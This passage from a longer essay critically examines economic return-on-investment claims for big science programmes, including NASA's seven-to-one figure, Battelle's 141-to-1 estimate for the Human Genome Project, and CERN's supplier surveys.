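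Greg Piefer, the founder of SHINE Technologies in Wisconsin, planned to sell fusion's by-products before producing power. The company would start by selling neutrons for inspecting industrial parts, then make medical isotopes, then recycle nuclear waste. In 2019 it began building a factory for molybdenum-99, which hospitals need for tens of millions of scans a year. The US government shared the cost of developing the process because it wanted a domestic supply of the isotope, so it was paying for the by-product directly.

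SHINE makes its neutrons by firing a beam of deuterium into tritium gas. This produces fusion, but it uses far more energy than it releases, and a bigger version would have the same problem. The company may learn to handle tritium and run a nuclear plant through its isotope business, and the profits could one day pay for research on a reactor. SHINE would still need a different kind of machine to generate power, and its engineers spend most of their time on products that don't require one.

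## Economic models behind the claim that NASA repaid seven dollars for one

NASA officials have often quoted an economic return without naming a source, whereas European officials who claim that ITER's contracts helped the economy can point to a published model. In June 2016 NASA's chief scientist, Ellen Stofan, said in a radio interview that a report had found a return of four dollars to the economy for every dollar spent on the agency. Keith Cowing, editor of the independent website NASA Watch, complained in *NASA Cannot Answer a Simple Basic Question on Its Value* (2016) that NASA couldn't back up the number. He had heard versions of the claim for decades, sometimes with six or eight dollars instead of four.

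The seven-dollar figure comes from a 1971 study by the Midwest Research Institute, although people sometimes date it to 1976, when two other economic studies for NASA appeared. Henry Hertzfeld reviewed all three studies, along with several others, in *Measuring the Economic Impact of Federal Research and Development Investment* in the mid-1980s. He thought nobody should try to calculate a single ratio for the space program, because its main purpose wasn't economic and people usually misquoted such ratios.

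### Growth accounting

The seven-dollar figure depends on a method called growth accounting, which builds on work by the economist Robert Solow. An economist first estimates how much a country's output should have grown because people worked more and had more machines and buildings to work with. The growth left over is called the residual:

*residual = output growth − (⅔ × labour growth) − (⅓ × capital growth)*

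The weights are the approximate shares of national income that go to workers and to owners of capital, which in this example are two-thirds and one-third. If output grows by 4 percent, labour by 1.5 percent and capital by 3 percent, labour and capital each account for one percentage point of growth, and the residual is two percentage points.

The next step is to divide the residual among its possible causes, such as better schooling, larger factories and new knowledge. Michael Evans (1976), in *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending*, cites Edward Denison's well-known estimate that advances in knowledge contributed 1.2 percentage points of the 1.8 percent annual growth in American output per unit of labour and capital between 1948 and 1969.

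Growth accounting is a reasonable way to show that new knowledge matters, but it is much less suited to finding out who produced that knowledge. The residual includes every improvement that the economist didn't measure separately, as well as any errors in the figures for output, labour and capital. Hertzfeld pointed out that some of those improvements don't come from research programs. Before research can affect national output, it also has to lead to an invention, and the invention to a product that people buy, but the method skips these steps.

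### How Midwest got seven to one

Midwest's economists started with the residual and subtracted their estimates for changes in the population, education, health, the length of the working week and economies of scale. They credited the rest to research. They then related these gains to past research spending, assuming that each dollar had an effect for up to 18 years. NASA had spent $29 billion between 1959 and 1969, and Midwest estimated that this would return $207 billion by 1987, or about seven dollars for each dollar spent, a return of 33 percent a year.

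Midwest estimated the return on all American research, public and private, and gave NASA a share in proportion to its spending, so the result was not evidence about NASA itself. The same method would give roughly seven to one for any other research program of the period. The Army's failed Micromodule program, which cost $26 million, would get credit for about $185 million in benefits.

Midwest's figure would still be a fair guess if NASA's research were typical, but that is doubtful. NASA estimated that about 91 percent of its budget went to development. Most of the money paid for designing and building spacecraft. A company that develops a new washing machine hopes to sell thousands, while NASA might fly a spacecraft only once.

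Hertzfeld also objected to the 18-year limit, because knowledge lasts and later inventors build on it. On that view, seven to one is too low. But the gains attributable to NASA can end while the knowledge is still useful, because another laboratory might have made the same discovery later.

### The Chase equation

Evans, who worked for the forecasting firm Chase Econometrics, made a serious attempt to fix the main weakness in Midwest's study. He separated NASA's research from everyone else's and used the data to estimate how much each had contributed.

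He began by calculating the residual for every year. He then used regression, a statistical method that finds the combination of factors that best fits a set of data, to explain how the residual had changed over the 15 years from 1960 to 1974. Slightly simplified, his equation was:

*productivity growth = −1.81 + 0.426 × NASA research + 0.074 × other research + 0.031 × industry mix − 0.157 × capacity use*

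Productivity growth is the residual, measured in percent a year, and the two research terms are measured in dollars per $1,000 of national output. Industry mix tracks shifts between high-technology and low-technology industries, and capacity use tracks how close factories were to their limits. Evans expected capacity use to have a negative coefficient, because companies bring back old machines and hire untrained workers during a boom.

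Research spending takes time to have an effect, so Evans used a weighted average of past spending. The effect began after two years, peaked after five and had ended by the eighth. He estimated the exact weights from the data, but used the same ones for NASA and other research because separate weights gave unreasonable results.

Taken at face value, the figures of 0.426 for NASA's research and 0.074 for other research mean that a dollar of NASA's research did almost six times as much for productivity. NASA made a similar claim in a booklet about the space shuttle, reproduced in American Spacecraft's *Economic Impacts of Space Shuttle*. The agency cited recent evidence that space programs had "a more potent effect on the economy" than most other research, and argued that such benefits should "weigh heavily" when Congress set the shuttle's budget.

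The rate of return follows from the first coefficient. If NASA spends one extra dollar for every $1,000 of national output, productivity eventually rises by 0.426 percent. Since 0.426 percent of $1,000 is $4.26, a dollar spent once raises output by $4.26 in every later year. The same calculation gives 74 cents for other research.

Evans allowed two more years for higher productivity to lower prices and for customers to respond. In his timetable, a dollar of NASA research raises output by 26 cents in the fifth year, 96 cents in the sixth, and the full $4.26 from the tenth year onwards. He then looked for the discount rate, *r*, at which all these gains together are worth exactly the dollar that NASA spent:

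*0.26/(1+r)⁵ + 0.96/(1+r)⁶ + 1.90/(1+r)⁷ + 2.88/(1+r)⁸ + 3.74/(1+r)⁹ + 4.26/(1+r)¹⁰ + … = 1*

The return is 43 percent a year, compared with 21 percent for other research. This calculation assumes a gain of $4.26 in every year after the tenth, forever. Ending the gains after the tenth year lowers the return only to 38 percent, because gains in the distant future count for little at such a high discount rate.

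### The figures of 14, 23 and 83 billion dollars

Chase's study also contains several dollar figures that are easy to confuse. All of them are in 1958 dollars.

| Gain in national output | What it measures | Extra NASA spending by then |
|---|---|---|
| $4.26 billion | Gain in the tenth year, and each year after, from spending an extra $1 billion once | $1 billion |
| $14 billion | Gain in the tenth year from spending an extra $1 billion every year | $10 billion |
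| $23.3 billion | The same gain, including effects on prices and demand | $10 billion |
| $83.6 billion | Total gain over all ten years, including effects on prices and demand | $10 billion |

The $14 billion is the sum of what the first six years' spending produces in the tenth year. The first year's spending produces $4.26 billion, the second year's $3.74 billion, and so on down to $0.26 billion from the sixth year's. The last four years' spending hasn't had time to raise productivity.

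To get from $14 billion to $23.3 billion, Evans put the productivity gains into his firm's model of the American economy, which had 125 statistical equations. In the model, higher productivity reduces costs and therefore prices, so people can buy more and companies hire more workers. By 1984, prices were 2 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, and the economy had 800,000 more jobs. About $2 billion of the $23.3 billion was the ordinary effect of extra government spending on demand.

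Part of the increase seems to come from Chase's model applying the same percentage gains in productivity to a larger economy. The $14 billion is 2.1 percent of average national output between 1960 and 1974, which was $663.5 billion. The model forecast output of $1,091 billion for 1984, and 2.1 percent of that is $23 billion. But Evans's equation measures research as a share of output, so an extra billion dollars should raise productivity by a smaller percentage in a larger economy. Correcting for this would reduce the productivity gain by about a fifth.

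The $23.3 billion is the estimated gain in one year, after ten years of extra spending. Even if the estimate were right, calling it a return of 23 to 1 would be a mistake, because that ratio divides the gain by only one year's extra spending. Hertzfeld makes the same mistake when he describes the $14 billion as a cumulative return of 14 to 1.

Dividing $83.6 billion by the $10 billion spent gives a more sensible ratio, about 8.4 to 1. But this ratio doesn't discount later gains, and it leaves out everything after 1984. It also includes roughly $20 billion from the ordinary multiplier on government spending. Evans assumed that the government would borrow the money for NASA instead of raising taxes or cutting other programs, so the calculation omits opportunity cost.

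In another part of the study, he did hold total federal spending constant, moving $1 billion from other programs to NASA and comparing the forecasts for 1975 with and without the shift. The shift added about 20,000 manufacturing jobs, but national output, adjusted for inflation, was $820.7 billion either way. Any advantage for NASA must therefore come from the long-term effect on productivity, and the evidence for that is the coefficient of 0.426.

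### Why the coefficient was fragile

Senator William Proxmire, a well-known critic of government waste, asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to examine Chase's work. GAO's *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development* (1977) called the work useful as exploratory research but not convincing proof that the benefits were as large as Evans said. According to Hertzfeld, GAO found the equation very unstable.

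Fifteen years is very little data for an equation with this many factors, and NASA's spending rose and fell only once in that time. Productivity grew quickly from 1970 to 1972, several years after Apollo's budget peaked, and Evans thought the timing was "much more than a coincidence". He may have been right, but anything else that raised productivity in those three years would fit the data just as well.

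The productivity figures were doubtful. Evans needed to know how much the economy could have produced each year at full capacity. He used a government series that rose almost in a straight line, so most of the ups and downs in his residual came from his own estimates of labour and capital. By his measure, American technology went backwards in 1965, 1966 and 1967. He explained that booms force companies to use less efficient workers and machines. This is plausible, but it means the residual was measuring more than technology.

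Evans knew that people found his results too good, and he ran sixty more versions of the equation to test them. Hertzfeld describes this less favorably, writing that Chase tried about sixty versions and picked the one that seemed best without clearly explaining why. Some of Evans's choices were cautious, such as assuming that research took two years to have any effect, when one year would have given NASA a larger coefficient. But he started the data in 1960, because NASA had spent little before then, and this raised the coefficient. Starting in any year from 1956 to 1959, with everything else the same, gave a coefficient between 0.283 and 0.318.

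Evans also assumed that the other research in the equation did more good when the economy had spare capacity, but he didn't make the same adjustment for NASA's research. In the sixty versions, NASA's coefficient averaged 0.376 with the adjustment to other research and 0.272 without it.

Evans also reported a "least favorable" version, which combined the changes his critics had suggested. NASA's return was still 34 percent, and he concluded that the main findings held up. However, the rate of return understates how much had changed. NASA's coefficient dropped from 0.426 to 0.231, so the yearly gain from each dollar fell by nearly half, from $4.26 to $2.31. The return fell much less because the gains arrive so late that even a small change in the discount rate greatly changes their value. The equation now explained only 34 percent of the variation in productivity growth, compared with 88 percent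 in the version Evans preferred, and NASA's effect was no longer distinguishable from zero by the usual 95 percent standard.

In 1980 NASA asked Chase to repeat the work with more years of data. Chase couldn't repeat it exactly because government statisticians had since revised the figures. It also found that some of the original variables didn't measure what they were supposed to. After making some corrections, Chase found that the effect of NASA's research on productivity was not statistically different from zero.

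### The industry study

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also looked for NASA's effect on individual industries, at the agency's request. An effect too small to see in the whole economy might be visible in industries close to aerospace. The bureau estimated a similar equation for each industry, using data from 1960 to 1975.

NASA's research had a positive effect in three industries, a negative effect in 33, and an effect indistinguishable from zero in the other 16. The bureau tested these results at the 90 percent confidence level, so chance alone would produce about three positive and three negative results among the 52 industries. The three positive results are therefore no evidence that NASA's research helped.

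That kind of luck can't explain as many as 33 negative results. NASA might have harmed some industries by hiring away their engineers, which was one of Alvin Weinberg's worries about big science. But the equations all used the same history of NASA spending and covered much the same business cycle, so a single coincidence could have affected most of them. The period began at the peak of a boom and ended in a slump. The bureau also suspected that its measure of NASA's research was tracking government purchases, which could rise or fall without any change in knowledge.

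These are reasonable grounds for rejecting the negative results, but they are also grounds for distrusting Chase's positive result, which came from nearly the same years and a similar method.

### What the failure to find an effect means

"Not statistically different from zero" means that the data are consistent with no effect, but they may also be consistent with a large one, so the result doesn't show that NASA's research was worthless. For example, an estimated gain of $2 per dollar, with a margin of error of $5 either way, would be consistent with a true gain of zero or of $6. Hertzfeld doesn't give the margin of error for Chase's 1980 estimate, so it is hard to tell which returns the estimate rules out.

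The margin of error was probably wide. NASA's research spending was about a quarter of one percent of national output. If it raised output by exactly as much as it cost, the gain would be smaller than the statistical error in the output figures. Hertzfeld compared the method to looking for a needle in a haystack with a pitchfork. Kantor and Whalley later avoided part of this problem by comparing different parts of the country, which gave them far more than 15 observations.

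The benefits may also have arrived too late for these studies to detect. Satellites first sent data to the ground in the late 1950s, but the satellite communications industry took until the late 1970s to develop fully, even though it had large firms and plenty of customers. Evans defended his shorter timetable with a survey in which companies expected basic research to lead to large-scale production in 8.6 years on average, and development work to do so in 3.5. But those companies were describing research on their own products, while a spinoff has to reach someone who wasn't looking for it. In NASA's records of 87 inventions by its contractors, the first commercial use came an average of 5.2 years after the first funding. That is close to Evans's timetable, but an invention only begins to affect the economy when it is first used.

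There were other reasons to think that research in general paid off. Elmer Staats, the head of the General Accounting Office, testified to Congress on the subject in May 1976, more than a year before the office published its review of Chase. *Statement of Elmer B. Staats* (1976) quotes a report that called research's contribution to growth and productivity "positive, significant, and high", though understood "in broad and general terms only". This makes a positive return from NASA's research likely, but it doesn't support a figure of seven to one or Chase's finding that NASA's research was far better than everyone else's.

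In 1986, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that relying on economic calculations to make decisions about research was "not promising". It preferred expert analysis and judgment, and found that even companies mostly chose their research that way.

### Adding up the winners

Economists can study individual inventions and add up the results instead of starting with the whole economy. For each invention, they estimate how much customers save, or how much more than the price they would be willing to pay. This is a better measure of benefit than sales, which Chapman counted in the tally that Pike used.

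Mathematica's *Quantifying the Benefits to the National Economy from Secondary Applications* (1976) covers four technologies that NASA had helped to develop. For each one, Mathematica's researchers asked experts outside the agency how much later it would have arrived without NASA. They counted only the benefits of having it sooner, which is the right way to handle the counterfactual. Their estimates for 1975 to 1984 were:

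| Technology | Benefit due to NASA |
|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | $5.08 billion |
| Insulation for very cold liquids | $1.05 billion |
| NASTRAN, software for analysing structures | $0.70 billion |
| Gas turbines for generating electricity | $0.11 billion |
| Total | $6.95 billion |

The quality of the evidence varies, and the insulation estimate is the most concrete. It compares the new material with the next best one and calculates how much companies save when transporting liquid hydrogen, helium and nitrogen, because less liquid boils away and the tanks are lighter. For NASTRAN, Mathematica telephoned a sample of users and asked how much money the program saved them.

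Nearly three-quarters of Mathematica's total comes from integrated circuits, and that portion depends on how much NASA sped up their development. Historians with access to company records and purchase figures have been unable to settle this, so the experts Mathematica consulted were probably making educated guesses. If NASA made no difference to the timing, the total falls to less than $2 billion.

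Mathematica chose cases in which people widely acknowledged NASA's role and the benefits were likely to be large. It rightly warned that the results therefore couldn't be used to estimate the total benefit of NASA's research. But in the same document it noted that $7 billion is more than twice NASA's yearly budget. That comparison is misleading because the technologies came from many years of work and the benefits cover a decade. Compared with the $29 billion that Midwest counted for NASA's first eleven years, $7 billion is about 24 cents on the dollar, and adjusting for inflation would make it less. This second comparison understates the return, however, because it treats four technologies as everything NASA's research produced.

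In 1977 another firm, Mathtech, calculated a benefit-cost ratio for each of nine of the more successful inventions that had reached the market, or were about to, through NASA's technology-sharing program. The lowest was 3 to 1, for research on how trains and tracks affect each other. The cardiac pacemaker and a breathing system for firefighters each had ratios of 4 to 1, a laser tool for removing cataracts 41 to 1, a nickel-zinc battery 68 to 1, and zinc-rich coatings 340 to 1.

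The nine ratios average 54, mostly because of the coatings, but their median is 8. Some of the products weren't ready for sale, so Mathtech estimated how likely they were to succeed. Nobody had checked these forecasts by the time Hertzfeld wrote his review eight years later.

Hertzfeld's main concern was that Mathtech counted only the cost of adapting each invention and bringing it to market, not the cost of the original research. Suppose a coating produces benefits of $34 million, transferring it to industry costs $100,000, and the research behind it cost $10 million. The ratio of benefits to costs is 340 to 1 if only the transfer counts and about 3.4 to 1 if the research counts too. Dividing the benefits by NASA's whole budget, as Pike did with Chapman's figures, would bring the ratio close to zero.

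There is a good argument for counting only the cost of the transfer program. NASA needed the research for its missions and would have paid for it anyway. Without the program, the results might have stayed in government files, so the only extra cost of getting the benefits was the cost of the program. This is the right comparison for a member of Congress deciding whether NASA should have an office that helps companies use its inventions. Mathtech also tried to exclude benefits that would have occurred without the program.

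But the argument works only if the mission has already justified the research. A supporter who excludes the cost of the research because the Moon program funded it can't then cite the 340 to 1 ratio as a reason to fund the Moon program.

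## The Human Genome Project and the claim of 141 dollars for one

For the Human Genome Project, Battelle added up the sales of companies that work with genes, the extra sales of those companies' suppliers, and the sales of businesses where employees of both spend their pay. The total for 1988 to 2010 was $796 billion. Battelle divided this by the $5.6 billion, in 2010 dollars, that the US government had spent on the project, and got 141 to 1. This was a simpler method than the one behind the claim that NASA returned seven dollars for every dollar spent. The economists who made that claim were trying to work out how much research had raised productivity.

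The Life Technologies Foundation, the charitable arm of a company that sold gene-sequencing machines, paid for the report. Drake's *What is the Human Genome Worth?* quotes the company's chief executive, Greg Lucier, explaining that "we didn't really know how much value was created so far".

### How an input-output model works

Battelle used an input-output model, which starts from a table of what industries buy from one another. Imagine an economy with only two industries:

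| Use of each dollar of sales | Laboratories | Chemical companies |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chemicals | 40 cents | 0 |
| Buying laboratory tests | 0 | 50 cents |
| Wages and profits | 60 cents | 50 cents |

Suppose the government pays laboratories $100 for research. To do it, the laboratories buy $40 of chemicals. To make those, the chemical companies buy $20 of laboratory tests, for which the laboratories buy another $8 of chemicals, and so on in smaller and smaller rounds. In the end the laboratories have sold $125 of services and the chemical companies $50 of chemicals, so output, which here means total sales, has risen by $175.

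The $175 of sales includes $100 of wages and profits. If the recipients spend half of that on haircuts, and barbers spend half of what they earn on haircuts, this adds 50 + 25 + 12.50 + …, or another $100. Total output is then $275, so the multiplier is 2.75. Economists call the original $100 the direct effect, the $75 of extra trade between firms the indirect effect, and the $100 of haircuts the induced effect.

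Output counts some things twice. The government's $100 already covers the first $40 of chemicals, but the model counts that $40 again as a sale by the chemical companies. Value added, the sum of wages and profits, avoids this. Before workers spend their wages on things like haircuts, value added is exactly $100, the amount the government put in.

The model also assumes that the chemists and barbers had time to spare. If they were already busy, some of the new sales replace sales they would have made anyway. The answer would still be $275 if the laboratories' research had failed completely, because the model calculates it from spending alone.

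### What Battelle counted

Battelle used IMPLAN, a commercial model with more than 420 industries instead of two. The table shows where the $796 billion came from, in billions of 2010 dollars.

| Source | Direct effect | Total output | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project, 1988–2003 | 5.6 | 16.8 | 2% |
| Later federal genomics research, 2004–2010 | 7.2 | 21.5 | 3% |
| The genomics industry, 1993–2010 | 252.0 | 757.9 | 95% |
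| Total | 264.8 | 796.3 | 100% |

Each dollar the project spent led to about three dollars of output. The other 138 dollars come almost entirely from counting the whole American genomics industry as a result of the project. Battelle estimated the industry's size from employment records for companies in five lines of business, such as genetic testing and laboratory instruments. It then added a share of drug companies' research spending, and raised that share from 3 percent to 20 percent by 2010.

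To justify crediting the project with all this, Battelle asked leading people in the field where they would be without it. One replied that "the industry would not exist". But by Battelle's count, the industry already employed 15,254 people in 1993, about 10,000 of them making instruments. The government had then spent a sixth of the project's money, and the first draft of the genome was seven years away. If the industry had stayed at its 1993 size, it would still have provided about 275,000 of the 591,000 job-years that Battelle credited to the project. Battelle tried to include only companies whose products or survival the sequencing had influenced, but a company can benefit from the genome and still owe most of its sales to other things.

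A second report, published the same day, shows how much this choice matters. It came from United for Medical Research, a coalition that lobbies for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and it covered the agency's whole budget for 2010. According to Gitlin, a policy analyst at NIH's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the report found that $31.2 billion of spending had generated more than $68 billion. That is about 2.2 to 1 for medical research in general, and the genome project is unlikely to have been 64 times as productive.

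### The economists' objections

Bruce Weinberg, an economist at Ohio State University, told Drake that Battelle's work was conventional and reasonably done "for what it is", but that it counted the people who sequenced the genome as a benefit. "Those aren't the benefits, those are the costs of sequencing the genome," he said. Their income made up $3.2 billion of the $5.6 billion spent on the project.

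Other critics objected that Battelle had left some spending out of the cost. Other countries helped to pay for the project, and companies put their own money into genomics. The government also kept funding the field after 2003, while Battelle counted benefits up to 2010. Battelle's 2013 update, *Impact of Genomics on the US Economy*, addressed the last omission by giving two ratios. It estimated total output up to 2012 at $965 billion and value added, which the first report had not given, at $462 billion. The table extends the update's calculation, in 2012 dollars.

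| Cost counted | Amount | Output per dollar | Value added per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project alone | $5.4 billion | 178 | 85 |
| The project and later federal research | $14.5 billion | about 65 | 32 |
| All direct spending, public and private | $333 billion | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The last row includes everything customers paid genomics companies. Counting that money as a cost lowers the ratio to the model's ordinary multiplier, which reflects nothing specific to the genome.

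Part of the rise from 141 to 178 came from a correction to how Battelle adjusted for inflation. Battelle switched to a different price series, which lowered the project's inflation-adjusted cost from $5.6 billion to $5.4 billion even though a dollar bought less in 2012 than in 2010. With the old series, the new ratio would have been about 162.

Cossins reports in *Genomics Investment Boosts US Economy* that Julia Lane, an economist at the American Institutes for Research, called the new numbers "ridiculous". In *The Payoff of Big Science*, Morrow challenged Battelle's examples because scientists had made many of the discoveries, and companies had put products on sale, years before even a rough draft of the genome existed. Herceptin, a cancer drug in Battelle's first report, went on sale in 1998.

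Battelle also ignored other uses for the money. Martin Grueber, one of the report's authors, told Drake that he knew about opportunity costs and the possibility of lower taxes, but "we weren't getting engaged in that discussion". He wanted a broad view of how the project had affected research, jobs and industry, and thought an input-output model was the best way to get one. Lucier called the method "actually pretty conservative".

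Grueber's defence is reasonable as a description of how large the genomics industry has become. The first report warned that economic impact might not be the best measure of a public program. But it also called 141 to 1 a "return on investment", which is a claim about what the government's money caused.

### The figure in politics

NHGRI (2011) publicized the 141-dollar figure that November and described Battelle's work as "an independent study", although a maker of sequencing machines had paid for it. Francis Collins, the NIH director who had led the genome project, called it "a pretty amazing return on investment" in an email quoted in The Scientist's *Billion dollar babies of the human genome*.

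In April 2013, two months after his State of the Union address, President Obama again used the rounded figure of $140 when he announced the BRAIN Initiative, a program to map the activity of the human brain. The Los Angeles Times' *Ambitious effort aims to map brain* describes this as an attempt to fend off budget-cutters in Congress. Obama's wording in *Remarks on Science and Technology* (2013) was "$1 of investment, $140 in return". Just before that, he said that Apollo "gave us, eventually, CAT scans", though Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CT scanner at EMI.

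United for Medical Research sponsored Battelle's update two months later, with extra money from Life Technologies. Automatic budget cuts had just reduced research funding, and Fierce Biotech's *Genomics industry contributed $1 trillion to U.S. economy in last 25 years* called the report "likely a tactic" to persuade Congress to keep paying.

Obama repeated the claim of a $140 return per dollar in January 2015, when he proposed a program to tailor medical treatment to patients' genes. In *Obama Juices the Genome Numbers*, the fact-checker Dave Levitan called the number outdated because the 2013 update had reduced the return to about $66. This was a little unfair, since the update had also raised the return for the project alone to $178. His stronger objection was that the original figure compared benefits up to 2010 with costs only up to 2003.

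Barry Bozeman, a policy analyst at the University of Georgia, predicted in 2011 that a ratio like 141 to 1 would do little to persuade academics but be useful to "people who are already advocating expansion" of research programs. The U.S. Department of Energy, which helped run the project, lists the ratio on its website and notes that economists questioned the model.

### Gains in health

Robert Topel, an economist at the University of Chicago, thought Battelle had measured the wrong thing. For medical research, he told *Nature*, the question was "what health benefits have people got out of it", now and in the future. The blogger Mike the Mad Biologist (2013), in *The Human Genome Project Is Responsbile for Eleventy Gajillion Dollars*, found this unfair, because Battelle had set out to measure economic activity, not health. But a politician who wants to know whether the project was worth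 its cost needs an answer to Topel's question.

Battelle's first report lists medical advances without putting a value on them. By 2011 scientists had found the genes behind about 3,000 single-gene diseases. Doctors were using genetic tests to diagnose rare diseases, choose some cancer drugs and set the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. But according to the report, patients might not yet notice much difference in everyday care outside some areas of cancer treatment.

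It is hard to say how many of these advances needed the project. In *Remarks by the President on Precision Medicine*, Obama introduced Bill Elder, a medical student with cystic fibrosis, to show what genetics could do. In 2012 Elder took a new drug aimed at the mutation behind 4 percent of cases, and within hours he could breathe through his nose for the first time in his life. But Collins and other scientists had found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, the year before the project formally began. The project made such searches far faster, which probably helped patients with other diseases more than Elder.

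The health gains would not have to be enormous to cover the cost. If preventing a death is worth $9 million, roughly the value American regulators used at the time, preventing 600 deaths would cover the project's $5.4 billion. Including the cost of later federal research raises the number to about 1,600. Drugs and tests also cost money to develop and make, so the number needed is higher still. Even so, the project could easily have been worth its cost without returning anything like 141 dollars for one.

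### The falling cost of sequencing

The clearest technical change since the project is the price of reading a genome. NHGRI estimates that the first one cost between $500 million and $1 billion, including the maps that scientists needed before they could start. Producing a second one with the methods of 2003 would have cost about $50 million. By 2006 a good draft cost $14 million, and by late 2015 less than $1,500. (Obama had said "less than $2,000" that January, when NHGRI's latest average was $4,905.)

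The cost of sequencing a human genome fell 10- to 20-fold between the first genome and a hypothetical second one, and more than 30,000-fold in the twelve years after the project ended. The comparison is rough because the later genomes are less thoroughly checked, but most of the fall clearly came after the project.

The project's laboratories used improved versions of a method that the British biochemist Frederick Sanger published in 1977. *The effect of next-generation sequencing technology on complex trait research* describes the next 28 years, which include the whole project, as a time of gradual progress. Costs began to fall sharply when laboratories switched to a new generation of machines, which NHGRI's sequencing centres did at the start of 2008. One of the most important machines came from Solexa, a company in Cambridge, England. Two scientists there, Shankar Balasubramanian and David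 Klenerman, developed its chemistry between 1997 and 2006, according to *From early methods for DNA diagnostics to genomes and epigenomes*. The American company Illumina bought Solexa in 2007.

Public money also helped lower the cost of sequencing. In 2004, after the project had ended, NHGRI began giving grants aimed at cutting the cost of a genome from about $10 million to $100,000, and eventually to $1,000. Greenleaf and Sidow (2014), in *The future of sequencing*, thought the institute's investments had "seeded" much of the progress.

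The project contributed the reference genome. The new machines are cheap partly because they read DNA in short pieces, often 75 to 150 letters long, where the older ones managed more than 500. Short pieces are hard to put in order from scratch but much easier to match against a finished sequence. Since 2008, NHGRI has assumed in its cost figures that a reference is available. The project deserves credit for making cheap sequencing useful and for being a large customer for the early machine-makers, but not for the whole fall in price.

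### Mission or spinoff

Almost all of the genome project's medical benefits were intended, although Obama mentioned the project just after saying that some of the best products "spin off completely from unintended research". Battelle describes better health as part of the project's ultimate goal, and the official aims included better tools for analysing data and the transfer of technology to private companies. A genetic test for cancer risk therefore counts as mission value, and a cheaper sequencing machine arguably does too.

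Some uses of genomics were more incidental and much closer to spinoffs. Investigators have used it to identify victims of the September 11 attacks and to trace illegal trade in endangered animals, and anthropologists use it to study ancient migrations. Battelle did not estimate the value of these uses separately.

The project is therefore a poor precedent for a Moon landing or a particle collider. Its planners set out to make a tool that thousands of other researchers would need, and those researchers used it. This is good evidence for funding shared scientific tools, but little evidence that a program with an unrelated goal will produce useful things by accident.

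### The genes that Celera sequenced first

Heidi Williams, an economist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied whether it mattered that the project gave its data away. Celera, a rival private company led by the scientist Craig Venter, began sequencing in 1999 and published an incomplete draft in 2001. The public laboratories had to post their sequences online within 24 hours. Celera let academics use its data free for non-commercial research, but drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Celera's restrictions on a gene ended once the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 the project had sequenced every gene that Celera had.

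Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, identified 1,682 genes, about 6 percent of the total, that initially only Celera had sequenced. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Companies and hospitals offered diagnostic tests using 3 percent of Celera's genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

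Celera's genes might have been less interesting to begin with. The public project had deliberately started with some genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease. Williams found that scientists had written less about Celera's genes before anyone sequenced them. She therefore followed each gene over time and found that research on it increased once the restrictions ended.

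She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project released in 2002 with the 635 it released in 2003. Earlier publications gave no clear sign that the project had picked the better genes first. The two groups were soon the subject of similar numbers of publications each year, but scientists continued to know less about what the second group did. The gap was consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research. Overall, Williams estimated that Celera's terms reduced later research and products by 20 to 30 percent.

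This is much better evidence than Battelle's, because it compares similar genes under different rules. It also suggests a more realistic counterfactual than a world without genomics. If Celera would have produced its draft anyway, the public project's main contribution was a more complete genome that everyone could use. Without the project, though, Celera's restrictions could have lasted much longer than two years, and Celera might never have started. *Academic medical centers as innovation ecosystems to address population –omics challenges* calls the public effort "a critical catalyst" for the company's creation.

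Williams did not assess whether Celera did more harm than good. After the company announced its plans in 1998, the public project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003, and having the whole genome two years earlier could outweigh the research lost on 6 percent of genes. Her result also doesn't apply to every kind of private ownership. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that patents on average made no important difference to later research or commercial investment.

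## Supplier surveys and cost-benefit studies at CERN

Battelle credited the Human Genome Project with nearly a whole industry's sales, but never worked out how much business each company owed to the project. CERN has tried to find this out about its own suppliers since the 1970s by asking them how many extra sales they won because of their CERN contracts. More recently, economists have looked for the same effect in company accounts.

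### The 1984 survey

CERN's best-known survey appeared in December 1984. *Second CERN Utility Study (SCUS)*, by Blackburne, Bianchi-Streit and colleagues, lists the seven people who worked on it. Six were CERN staff and so had an interest in a favorable result. The seventh, H. Schmied of the University of Strasbourg, had written CERN's first survey in 1975.

Webre examined the 1984 survey for the Congressional Budget Office, with comments from two members of the survey team. CERN had about 6,000 suppliers and classed 519 of them as high technology, a category that included steel and welding and that CERN did not define. The team interviewed managers at 160 of these firms about contracts from 1973 to 1982. A manager might estimate how much a CERN contract had improved the firm's production methods, and then how much this had added to its sales to other customers, or would add by 1987. The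 interviews took place between May 1982 and June 1984, so a substantial part of the reported gain was a forecast.

Before corrections, the firms reported 4.2 francs of extra sales for every franc CERN had spent. The figure was 7.2 in electronics, optics and computers, because a few firms reported enormous gains. The team screened out irregular answers and removed sales that probably resulted from CERN contracts before 1973, which made up 15 percent of the total. This brought the ratio down to 3.0. Scaled up to all 519 firms, that ratio implied that contracts worth 1.38 billion Swiss francs, in 1977 prices, had led to 4.08 billion francs of other sales. Electronics, optics and computers received 39 percent of the contract money and produced 55 percent of the extra sales.

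Forty of the firms had taken part in the earlier survey, so the team could check their managers' old forecasts against what had happened since. Individual managers were often wrong, but their errors mostly cancelled out and the total was close. That is reassuring about the forecasts, but it doesn't show that CERN caused the sales, because a manager can predict sales accurately and still not know what they would have been without CERN as a customer.

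The results for individual industries were much less stable than the average. Precision mechanics had the highest ratio of any field in Schmied's first survey, at 31.6, and the lowest in his second, at 1.4. With so few firms in each field, one very successful company can greatly change the result.

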